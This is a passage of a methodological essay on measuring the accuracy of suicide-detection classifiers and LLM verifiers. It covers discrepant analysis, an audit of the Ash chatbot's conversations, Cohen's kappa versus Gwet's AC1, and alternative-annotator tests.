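In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu rejected the defense, partly on numerical grounds and partly on the principle that a new test should have no role in deciding who truly has the disease. In discrepant analysis, the new test helps decide whose results are rechecked. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward. The revised score cannot be lower than the original, but it can still be lower than the true value.

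The FDA's example partly supports each side. Settling the disagreements moved the specificity estimate closer to the true value of 99.4% (from 97.2% to 100%) but moved the sensitivity estimate further from its true value. Missed cases are usually the main worry with a suicide classifier, so the defenders' point is not very reassuring here.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. Some researchers still used it, though. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, a 2010 study, the precision of a laboratory's own test rose from 71.0% to 84.3% after the researchers settled the disagreements. Some of that gain may be genuine, but the revised figures cannot show how much.

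A third judge who reviews only the disagreements can still show an operator which of its two systems is right more often when they differ. The FDA says an accuracy figure requires the judge to be a reference standard and to check at least some of the agreements too.

### When the verifier rejects a true case

A real verifier rejects some correct flags and upholds some wrong ones. If it has a 90% chance of upholding a correct flag and a 90% chance of rejecting a wrong one, then from the same 1,790 flags it upholds 720 of the 800 correct ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones. The operator sees 819 of the 1,790 flags confirmed and reports a precision of 45.8%.

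The reported precision is only a percentage point away from the true 44.7%, but this is luck, because the 80 correct flags that the verifier rejected nearly offset the 99 wrong ones that it upheld. At a base rate of 0.05%, the same verifier would uphold 36 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones. Reported precision would then be 13.1%, more than three times the true 3.8%.

Discrepant analysis can also occur here if a clinician re-reads only the 971 rejected flags. A perfect clinician would restore the 80 true cases, bringing the confirmed total to 899 and the precision estimate to 50.2%. That estimate is further from the truth than the one before the re-reading, because nobody re-read the 819 upheld flags and removed the 99 wrong ones. The re-reading is still worth doing for the sake of the 80 people whose texts were wrongly rejected, but its results shouldn't go into the precision figure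 unless somebody checks the upheld flags too.

In a check of stored text, a wrongly rejected flag only distorts an estimate. In a live second stage it cancels the response, and a person with suicidal thoughts sees no helpline banner. The sensitivity of the whole system is a product:

system sensitivity = *S*₁ × *S*₂

*S*₁ is the classifier's sensitivity, and *S*₂ is the share of correctly flagged texts that the verifier upholds. If the classifier missed 200 true cases, the system finds 80% × 90%, or 72%, of all true cases. If it missed 2,000, the system finds 25.7%. Either way, the operator sees precision rise from 44.7% to 87.9%. *S*₂ has to be measured on true cases that this classifier flagged, because the verifier's score on other texts may be higher or lower.

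The combined sensitivity of two stages cannot exceed that of either stage, so adding a verifier does the most harm to sensitivity when the verifier is less sensitive than the classifier it checks. In microbiology, it is accepted that a less sensitive test should not be used to confirm the results of a more sensitive one, according to Schachter, Hook and colleagues in *Confirming Positive Results of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests (NAATs) for Chlamydia trachomatis*. They showed that this rule holds even between different DNA-based tests. The CDC had suggested considering a second test wherever precision fell below 90%. Schachter, Chow and colleagues later evaluated three ways to do this in *Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis by Nucleic Acid Amplification Testing* and called the CDC's approaches "ill-advised".

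A large language model can be less sensitive than the classifier it checks. On Song and colleagues' indirect posts, GPT-5 with the "expert" prompt found 52%, while BERT found about 90%, as calculated from its F1 score. If GPT-5 with this prompt could cancel BERT's flags, the two together would find at most 52% of those posts.

By cancelling flags, the 90% verifier spares 891 people a needless banner but deprives 80 people of a useful one. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of one useful banner is less than the nuisance of about 11 needless ones, which is unlikely. At a lower base rate of 0.05%, the same verifier cancels about 225 wrong flags for each correct one, so a second stage is much easier to justify on a general chatbot than on a service whose users often talk about suicide.

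The operator can base different responses on different verdicts. The CDC noted that because treatment for chlamydia is safe, a clinic can offer it while waiting for the second test, or even after that test comes back negative. A banner is a similarly mild measure. The operator could show it as soon as the classifier flags a conversation, and use the verifier's answer only to decide whether a person reviews the conversation.

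## What did an audit of 20,000 real conversations establish?

Measuring how many true cases a classifier misses requires searching the conversations it did not flag. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 20,000 sessions between real users and Ash, an emotional support chatbot made by the New York company Slingshot AI. The company's press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, announced Ash in July 2025 as a free phone app, after 18 months of development and tests with 50,000 users.

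Slingshot had already tested Ash on scripted prompts, but its earlier evidence on safety in real use came only from flagged sessions. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who used Ash. The safety system flagged 76 sessions (1.02%), and clinicians found that the user had received crisis lines or emergency contacts in all 76. The study reports no review of the other 99%, and it excluded people who needed urgent help for suicidal thoughts.

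The audit has two versions. In the January 2026 version, a language model searched the 20,000 sessions and psychologists read some of the results. A later revision keeps the original counts, adds a random sample of 600 sessions and words its conclusions more carefully.

### From 20,000 sessions to 80 missed cases

Ash has two layers of protection. The model that talks to the user can recognize a disclosure and refer the user to 988, the US crisis line. A separate safety classifier reads the conversation and can trigger its own crisis response. This classifier already includes a verifier, a language model that upholds or cancels each flag raised by a sensitive first stage. When the audit counts a session as missed by the classifier, the first stage may have failed to flag it or the verifier may have cancelled the flag, and the published figures do not separate the two cases.

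For the audit, Slingshot added a third system, a language model that the paper calls the judge. The judge reads a whole session, along with summaries of the user's earlier sessions, and answers 1 (flag) or 0 (no flag). Slingshot ran it four times on every session because a language model can give different answers to the same text. Slingshot then sent two clinical psychologists the sessions that the judge flagged and the classifier did not.

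| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled at random | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive runs needed for a judge flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 | 80 |
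| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The psychologists agreed on 97% of the sessions, and a third settled the 11 on which they differed. (The paper gives the number reviewed as 343, one fewer than its own batch totals.)

The threshold for a judge flag rose between September and December, so the drop from 576 flags to 224 does not mean that risk fell. In September, 318 of the 576 flagged sessions had only one or two positive runs. Under the December rule, the judge would have flagged only the other 258, which is close to December's 224. The higher threshold also explains why psychologists confirmed 51% of the sessions they read in December but only 16% in September.

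The judge's prompt, which the paper prints in full, affected which sessions the psychologists could review. Under one of its rules, the judge should usually not flag users who say they won't act on their thoughts, are engaged in the conversation and want help, even if they have passive thoughts of death. The Columbia scale counts one such thought, the wish to be dead, as ideation. A judge that followed the prompt could therefore pass over sessions that a psychologist would label as true cases. The prompt also states that the detection system did not flag the session, which might make a model less inclined to flag it. If Slingshot used the same prompt for the 456 shared flags, that statement was false for them.

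Setting the two systems against each other gives four groups of sessions, and the psychologists read only one of them.

| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flagged** | 456, no human review reported | Number not published |
| **Classifier did not flag** | 344, all sent to psychologists, 80 confirmed | Number not published |

The right-hand column contains 19,200 sessions. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number that the classifier alone flagged, so the split between the two cells is unknown. In discrepant analysis, laboratories at least retest both kinds of disagreement. Here the psychologists saw sessions that only the judge flagged but none that only the classifier flagged, so they could not check whether the judge was wrong to clear any of those.

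### Three failures out of how many?

In 77 of the 80 confirmed sessions, Ash's conversational model gave the user crisis resources without prompting from the classifier. The other three sessions involved self-injury. In one, the user's final message included the letters "SH", which the psychologists read in context as a possible reference to self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline, though it recommended 988 two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a hotline. That user had received crisis resources a week before, received them again three days later, and left a comment saying the urge had passed.

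The January version called these three cases "edge cases" rather than genuine false negatives. The revision counts them all as failures, which is safer because a rule for excluding awkward cases is easy to apply too broadly once the results are known.

Both versions report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is the three failures divided by the 800 judge flags. The rate depends heavily on that choice of denominator.

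| Calculation | Result | What the denominator contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 20,000 | 0.015% | All sampled sessions, nearly all of them unread by a clinician |
| 3 / 800 | 0.38% | All judge flags, whether right or wrong |
| 3 / 536 | 0.56% | True cases among the judge's flags, if all 456 shared flags were correct |
| 3 / 80 | 3.75% | Confirmed cases that the classifier had missed |

Of the 800 sessions, 720 could not have added to the three failures. Psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 264 of them, so there was nothing for Ash to respond to. The other 456 were the shared flags, which the audit counted as handled because the classifier had fired. If the judge had wrongly flagged another 800 sessions, the reported failure rate would have halved without any change in how Ash treated users.

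The paper's methods section defines its main measure as failures per clinician-confirmed session, which is 3/80, or 3.75%. This is a useful measure of how often the chatbot also misses someone whom the classifier missed. It leaves out the people whom the classifier caught, so it is not the failure rate for all users at risk. If a classifier flag always led to crisis resources, the failure rate among all true cases that the judge flagged is between 0.56% and 3.75%, depending on how many of the 456 shared flags were correct.

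The preprint's abstract calls 0.38% a "lower-bound false negative rate". The count of three failures is a lower bound, since unread sessions may contain more, but the percentage also depends on the denominator. The lowest rate per session consistent with the audit is 3/20,000, or 0.015%, about 25 times smaller than 0.38%.

*Chatbot Safety* (Insel, 2026) later repeated the figure without explaining how its denominator was obtained. Insel gave 3 of 800 as the share of potentially high-risk conversations that slipped through and called the data reassuring, though he added that the judge might have missed other cases. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, joined Slingshot's advisory board in 2025.

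The January version also stated a false negative rate of 0 in 20,000 for suicide risk, although psychologists had by then read only 344 of those sessions (1.7%). The revision states instead that review "within the audit pipeline" confirmed no suicide-risk conversations that lacked crisis resources, which the evidence supports.

The shared flags also limit what the audit can establish about the classifier. If all 456 were correct, the classifier caught 456 of the 536 true cases that the judge flagged, or 85%. If half were correct, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the true cases that the judge could recognize.

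### Six true cases in a random sample

The revision's most valuable addition is a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions, which could include sessions from all four groups in the grid. Clinicians read the sample without knowing how the systems had labelled the sessions. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6 sessions (1.0%), and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

At the threshold of three runs in four, the judge flagged all 6 true cases and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594 conversations. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its precision 55% (6/11). Stamatis and colleagues describe this as a conservative setting that favors finding cases over avoiding false alarms, though it is the stricter of the two thresholds they used.

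A sensitivity of 100% sounds decisive, but it rests on six sessions. The standard way to express the uncertainty is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the judge's true sensitivity is *S*, and it catches or misses each case independently, its chance of catching all six is *S*⁶. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the value of *S* at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time:

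*S*⁶ = 0.025, so *S* = 0.025^(1/6) = 0.541

The interval therefore runs from 54.1% to 100%, as the paper reports. A judge that caught only 54.1% of true cases would still catch six out of six about once in every 40 such samples. (The calculation uses 2.5% rather than 5% because a two-sided interval normally leaves 2.5% at each end.)

When the count is neither zero nor the total, the same method needs two calculations. The upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the one observed, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count that high or higher would. For 3 failures in 80 sessions, the interval is 0.8% to 10.6%, so the chatbot may have failed as many as one in ten of the users whom the classifier missed. For the judge's precision of 6/11, the interval is 23% to 83%.

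The sample also allows an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity, although the paper does not report the classifier's scores on the 600 sessions. If 1% of all sessions are true cases, the 20,000 contain about 200. Psychologists confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed, so it caught at most 120, or 60%. The base rate is uncertain, with an exact interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.2%. At the top of that range, there would be about 430 true cases, and the classifier would have caught at most 81% of them. The estimate assumes that clinicians applied the same standard in both reviews, and any true cases that neither system flagged would lower it further.

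A classifier with a sensitivity of 60% would be a poor safeguard by itself. In Ash, the classifier backs up a conversational model, which responded to 77 of the 80 people the classifier missed. The results are better evidence for the conversational model than for the classifier.

### The rule of three

Stamatis and colleagues also use the sample to put an upper limit on how often the whole system fails, meaning that a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-injury and gets no crisis resources. They found no failures in 600 sessions, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if an event does not happen in *n* independent trials, its rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

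The rule comes from the same reasoning as the exact interval. If failures occur in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 600 sessions the rule gives 0.5%, and the exact answer is 0.498%. For very small samples the shortcut is too rough. With *n* = 6 it gives 50%, whereas the exact bound is 39%.

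The 0.5% bound is a share of all sessions, and only about 1% of sessions called for crisis resources. A chatbot that never offered them would therefore fail in only about 1% of sessions, so a bound of 0.5% still allows failure in about half of all true cases.

Users disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six sessions, and those six are the relevant sample for judging how well Ash serves such people. Ash failed in none of them, so the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 39%, or 46% as the upper end of a two-sided interval. A system that failed a third of these users would still have no failures in six sessions about 9% of the time, so the sample cannot rule out a failure rate that high. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 60 true cases without a failure, which at this base rate means reading about 6,000 randomly chosen sessions.

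The revision applies the rule of three again, to the 318 September sessions with one or two positive judge runs. It counts no failures among them, which gives an upper bound of 3/318, or 0.94%, on the failure rate. This was meant to test whether December's higher threshold was hiding failures. But psychologists read only 276 September sessions, and the three failures among those came from the group with at least three positive runs. At least 45 of the 318 therefore had no human review and were counted as successes because the classifier had flagged them. The result also concerns missing crisis resources, so it does not show that the higher threshold loses no true cases.

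Stamatis and colleagues observe that both bounds have the same order of magnitude as the 0.38%. That agreement means little, because the three percentages have different denominators: randomly chosen sessions, weakly flagged sessions and all judge flags.

The remaining estimate adjusts the three known failures for cases that the judge may have missed. If the judge's sensitivity is 100%, there are three failures in the 20,000 sessions, and if it is 54.1%, there are 3/0.541, or about 5.5. The calculation assumes that Ash fails equally often in the sessions the judge misses and in those it catches. That is doubtful, because Ash may well also miss a disclosure that is too vague for the judge to detect.

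Suppose the judge found 200 true cases and these were 54.1% of the total, so that it missed about 170 others. An estimate of 5.5 failures implies that Ash gave crisis resources in all but two or three of those 170 sessions. If Ash had failed in a fifth of them, there would be 34 more failures, still well within the 100 that a bound of 0.5% allows in 20,000 sessions. Although the bound from the random sample is wide, it is the one to rely on because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the judge.

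### Why read real conversations?

The argument for auditing real conversations holds despite this audit's weak figures. Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash and six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four published sets of test prompts. On two of the sets, every model responded safely nearly 100% of the time. Tests that every model passes can't show which one is safer, and the people who write test prompts have to guess how users will talk about suicide.

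Real users write things that a test author would be unlikely to invent. One user had worked out a private code with Ash, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colors stood for levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier flagged nothing, because no message mentioned suicide or self-harm. The conversational model recognized the code and gave crisis resources. A verifier that saw only the final message could not have understood it.

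Stamatis and colleagues present audits as a complement to testing before release, when there are no real conversations to audit. They limit their claims to suicide and self-injury, and say other dangers, such as mania or the reinforcement of delusions, may show different patterns. They also warn that results could differ for people with acute psychosis or those recently discharged from psychiatric care. In the January version, they aimed to measure only missed cases and left false alarms to later studies. The random sample has since provided a measure of the judge's false alarms, but not the classifier's.

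Another limit is that a session passed if the user received crisis resources, regardless of how good the rest of the reply was or whether the user called. The January version itself argued that judging safety only by whether hotline text is present can be misleading. By that argument, the session in which Ash talked a user through an urge may have gone better than some of the 77 that passed.

Slingshot built the chatbot, the classifier and the judge. It employs four of the paper's six authors and has funded research by a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University. The sixth, Jonah Meyerhoff, is at Northwestern University. Companies are often the only ones with access to such conversations, so an audit by the maker is much better than none, and the paper includes enough detail for readers to recalculate its main figures. But it does not name the model behind the judge, so outsiders cannot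 tell whether the same model also verifies the classifier's flags. If it does, the judge and the verifier might overlook the same disclosures.

Two missing results would be useful and take little work to report. The total number of sessions the classifier flagged, out of the 20,000, would fill in the empty cells of the grid. The classifier's labels for the 600 sessions that clinicians read would show directly how many of the six true cases it caught.

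## How is agreement with human raters measured?

In the Ash audit, the two psychologists gave the same answer on 97% of the sessions they read. This figure is their percent agreement, the share of texts that two raters label the same way. Percent agreement can be high even when the raters' judgments are unrelated. If two people each picked 6% of texts at random and called them suicidal, they would agree on about 89% of all texts, because neither would have picked most of them.

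Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If the two raters mark shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the texts as suicidal, then *P*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if the raters agree less often than expected by chance. For the two psychologists, kappa would be about 0.91 if each marked about 80 of the 343 sessions as true cases.

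### Why 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.80 or 0.11

Suppose a human rater and a verifier label two sets of 1,000 texts. Suicidal content is common in one set and rare in the other.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say suicidal | 450 | 10 |
| Only the human says suicidal | 50 | 50 |
| Only the verifier says suicidal | 50 | 50 |
| Both say not suicidal | 450 | 890 |
| **Percent agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
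| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.72% |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.11** |

In the first set, each rater marks half the texts as suicidal, so *P*ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5. In the second, each marks 6%, so *P*ₑ is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872 and kappa is 0.0128/0.1128.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this behavior in 1990, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* examines it in tables like these. Here the low kappa largely reflects the verifier's errors, although many researchers treat such values as a fault in the statistic. In the rare set, the verifier found 10 of the 60 texts that the human called suicidal, a sensitivity of 17%. Its sensitivity in the common set was 90%, a difference that percent agreement does not show.

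Kappa also falls as suicidal texts become rarer, even if the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A verifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 if half the texts are suicidal, 0.47 if 6% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. Its percent agreement is 90% each time. A low kappa can therefore mean that the verifier is poor or that suicidal texts are rare, and a reader needs the four counts in the confusion matrix to tell which.

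### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed replacing kappa with AC1, which *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presents as more stable. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of texts labelled positive, averaged over the two raters. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some texts and guess only on the rest, as if tossing a coin. He takes an even split of labels as a sign of guessing, so the chance term is largest, at 0.5, when half the labels are positive, and shrinks as one label becomes more common than the other.

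Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, argued for AC1 using diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, pairs of raters agreed on at least 88% of patients, yet one pair had a kappa of only 0.565. The same pair's AC1 was 0.757, which the researchers, who included Gwet, found more in line with the raw agreement.

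Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is really the *disagreement* that two independent raters would produce if both used the positive label equally often. As a result, AC1 can be close to 1 when the raters' labels are unrelated. The effect is large at the base rates that matter here:

| Human and verifier | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
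|---|---|---|---|
| The common set above | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The rare set above | 90% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Each marks 6% of texts at random | 88.7% | 0 | 0.87 |
| Human marks 6%, verifier never marks any | 94% | 0 | 0.94 |

The verifier in the last row misses every suicidal text yet has the highest AC1 in the table, which is a strong reason not to use AC1 alone for suicide labels.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use kappa or AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, along with Vach and Gerke's reply that switching to AC1 changes what is being measured. The choice can reverse a conclusion. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems labeled company filings. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, kappa rose slightly for all six pairs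 of systems, while AC1 fell slightly for all six. The difference must have come from how the two statistics correct for chance agreement, because a change in the disagreements themselves would have moved both in the same direction.

### Why kappa is always zero on a set of flags

In a retrospective check, the classifier has flagged every text, so its label is always "suicidal". If the verifier upholds a share *v* of the flags, the two systems agree on those texts only, so *P*ₒ = *v*. With *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = *v*, the agreement expected by chance is also *v*. Kappa is therefore (*v* − *v*)/(1 − *v*), which is zero for any *v* below 1, however accurate the verifier is. If the verifier upholds every flag, the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

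Kappa is also zero when one rater gives every item the same label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets in which one annotator always chose the same answer. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items and still had a kappa of 0.00.

Switching to percent agreement or AC1 does not help, because on this set both depend only on the share of flags the verifier upholds. Percent agreement between classifier and verifier equals that share. If the verifier upholds 90% of the flags, AC1 is 0.89, however many of those flags are wrong.

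Agreement is best measured between the verifier and human raters who labeled the same flags, because both can label a flag correct or incorrect. Of the earlier 1,790 flags, 800 were correct, and the verifier judged 90% of the correct flags and 90% of the incorrect ones accurately. Its kappa against a perfect human rater is 0.80. If it were equally accurate on a random sample of conversations with a base rate of 1%, its kappa would be 0.14. A kappa measured on flags should therefore not be quoted for a service's conversations in general.

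### More than two raters or two labels

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who choose between unordered labels. James lists statistics for other designs:

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Three or more raters, with the same number of labels for every text | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of raters, with some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two raters using ordered levels | Weighted kappa |
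| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It suits projects where each clinician reads only some of the texts, and it can handle ordered levels and numerical scores.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two raters choose different but nearby levels. On a scale of Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt, confusing neighboring levels is a less serious error than confusing Indicator with Attempt. It counts a third as much with linear weights and a ninth as much with quadratic weights, so a paper that reports weighted kappa should specify which weights were used.

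The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts. It has versions for a single rater and for the average of several. If one rater's reliability is 0.64, the average of five such raters has a reliability of 0.90, so the higher figure is a poor measure of how reliable a clinician is when working alone. An ordinary correlation is not a substitute, because a verifier that scored every text exactly two points below the clinician would correlate perfectly with the clinician without ever giving the same score.

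### The direction of the errors

All these statistics treat the two raters alike, so none of them separates misses from false alarms. Suppose human raters find that 500 of 1,000 flags are correct, and two verifiers re-read them all:

| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags upheld | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Verifier B | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0.80 |

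If used as a live second stage, verifier A would show a helpline banner to 100 people who did not need it, while verifier B would withhold the banner from 100 people who needed it. If one miss does as much harm as 20 needless banners, verifier B would do 20 times as much harm as verifier A, even though both have the same kappa.

F1 scores hardly distinguish the two either, at 0.91 for A and 0.89 for B. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) makes this point about language models that select papers for literature reviews. A later reading usually catches an irrelevant paper that the model included, but nobody rechecks the excluded papers for relevant ones. The paper therefore reports the number of lost studies separately. A check of suicide flags can likewise report the verifier's sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, with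 the counts used to calculate them.

### What counts as enough agreement?

Many papers interpret kappa using the bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers a later version by Altman, partly because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true, and warns that neither version helps much in judging what a result means clinically.

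The bands also don't account for the base rate. The kappa of the verifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity is "substantial" when half the texts are suicidal, "moderate" when 6% are and "slight" when 1% are. Applying the bands to AC1 is worse, since they would label the verifier that never finds a suicidal text "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke say the bands should not be used for AC1.

A better benchmark is how well human raters agree with each other on the same texts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, five experts and a language model labeled the same material. On one question, kappa was 0.77 between the model and the experts' combined label, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. The researchers also compared the model with each expert individually, to check that one lenient rater was not responsible for the result.

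Agreement with human raters is a weaker test when the raters disagree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a model judge had a kappa of 0.405 to 0.469 with human raters, slightly higher than the 0.395 between the humans, but all these values are low and come from only 30 items. Even raters who agree can be consistently applying a poor definition, which James describes as the difference between reliability and validity.

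The comparison must also use the same target for humans and models. Suppose three raters and a verifier are each right on 90% of texts, with independent errors. Two raters agree with each other 82% of the time, but the verifier agrees with the majority vote of all three 88% of the time, because the vote removes some individual mistakes. The verifier therefore appears more accurate than a human rater, even though their accuracy is the same.

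He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in evaluations of software. On a set of code samples that nine students had rated for readability, the model Mistral Large had an agreement of 0.28 with the students' median rating, against 0.23 among the students. When the researchers held out each student in turn and compared that student with the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.40. (With only 124 samples, the model's shortfall was not statistically significant.)

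Models can also seem better than humans on the items that humans dispute most, because selecting items on which certain raters disagreed makes those raters look worse than anyone else. He et al. tested this by putting a human rater in the model's place on disputed code summaries, and the human showed a lead of similar size.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a pass-or-fail test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts. Suppose three psychiatrists and a verifier label the same 100 texts:

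1. Set aside one psychiatrist, Dr. A. For each text, find the share of the other two who gave the same label as the verifier, and the share who gave the same label as Dr. A.
2. Count how often the verifier did at least as well as Dr. A, and how often Dr. A did at least as well as the verifier. Ties count for both. If the verifier was closer on 6 texts, Dr. A was closer on 10 and they tied on 84, the results are 90% and 94%.
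3. Subtract an allowance, *ε*, from Dr. A's result, because a model's labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Dr. A's 94% becomes 74%.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the verifier's result is significantly higher than the reduced one. Here it is, so the verifier "wins" against Dr. A.
5. Repeat this for the other two psychiatrists, with a correction for running several tests. The verifier passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

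The verifier beat Dr. A even though Dr. A was closer to the other psychiatrists more often. The verifier would not have won with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues say the allowance should reflect how expensive the raters are and how serious mistakes would be. These considerations conflict for suicide labels because psychiatrists are expensive but a missed case can be very serious.

A verifier can also pass the test while missing every suicidal text, if such texts are rare. Suppose all three psychiatrists call the same 5 of the 100 texts suicidal, and a verifier answers "not suicidal" every time. It matches the psychiatrists on 95 texts and does worse on 5, a deficit of 5 percentage points. An allowance of 0.2 permits a deficit of up to 20 points, so the verifier passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose giving more weight to texts with the rarer label.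 If the two labels count equally, the deficit grows to 50 points and the verifier fails.

They also describe a version of the test for projects with only one expert, which are common in suicide research. It measures whether the model agrees with the expert more than non-expert raters do. This version is easy to pass if the non-experts often disagree with the expert.

In experiments with six models, including GPT-4o, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. One dataset contained expert ratings of replies to questions from queer teenagers. Every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but all six failed on four of the other nine rating questions, so passing on one label is poor evidence that a model will pass on another.

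The original test requires the same people to label every text. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if any increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, for example, alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

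Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, the models passed in 95 of 201 pairings (47%). None passed on a dataset called Loneliness, where the human raters had an alpha of 0.90. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

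### When a majority vote hides a split

Both tests work without a known correct answer, but they favor a model that agrees with the majority of raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer achieves the best possible score. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups of raters usually passed.

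Suppose five psychiatrists label 100 texts and agree on 90 of them. On the other ten, including the student's message about sleeping until exams are over, the same two say "suicidal" and the other three say "not suicidal". A verifier that always gives the majority's label has a kappa of 1 with the majority vote, and that score doesn't reflect the experts' disagreement. But if the two in the minority are the only ones who treat adolescents, their reading of the student's message may well be better.

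Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of raters, which requires at least three labels per text from each group. They also recommend reporting results separately for texts with high, partial and low human agreement. If a single score is needed, they propose one that compares the model with individual raters and gives disputed texts less weight. This weighting is sensible for ranking models, but in suicide detection the disputed texts may include the indirect disclosures that a classifier is most likely to miss.

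An operator can also keep all five labels instead of reducing them to one. A helpline banner could require two of the five votes, and an alert to a relative could require four. The operator would then score the verifier separately for each decision, and the exam message would count as a positive for the banner and a negative for the alert.

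## How closely do language models match human raters on suicidal text?

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of a verifier. The study used an app that records everything a participant types, including messages, searches and private notes. Its 465 participants, aged 13 to 18, came from two groups at higher risk of suicide than most people their age. They typed more than six million entries.

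The first system was a word list. The researchers built it from older lists for adults and added teenage slang and the code words young people use to get around content filters. In the first group, it flagged 8,247 of 2.14 million entries (0.39%). Trained staff read every flagged entry and found that 4,399 (53%) were related to suicide, including jokes, song lyrics and worries about friends. Only about 14.5% of those were serious statements about the writer's own current suicidal thoughts or behavior, and about 20% were jokes or exaggeration.

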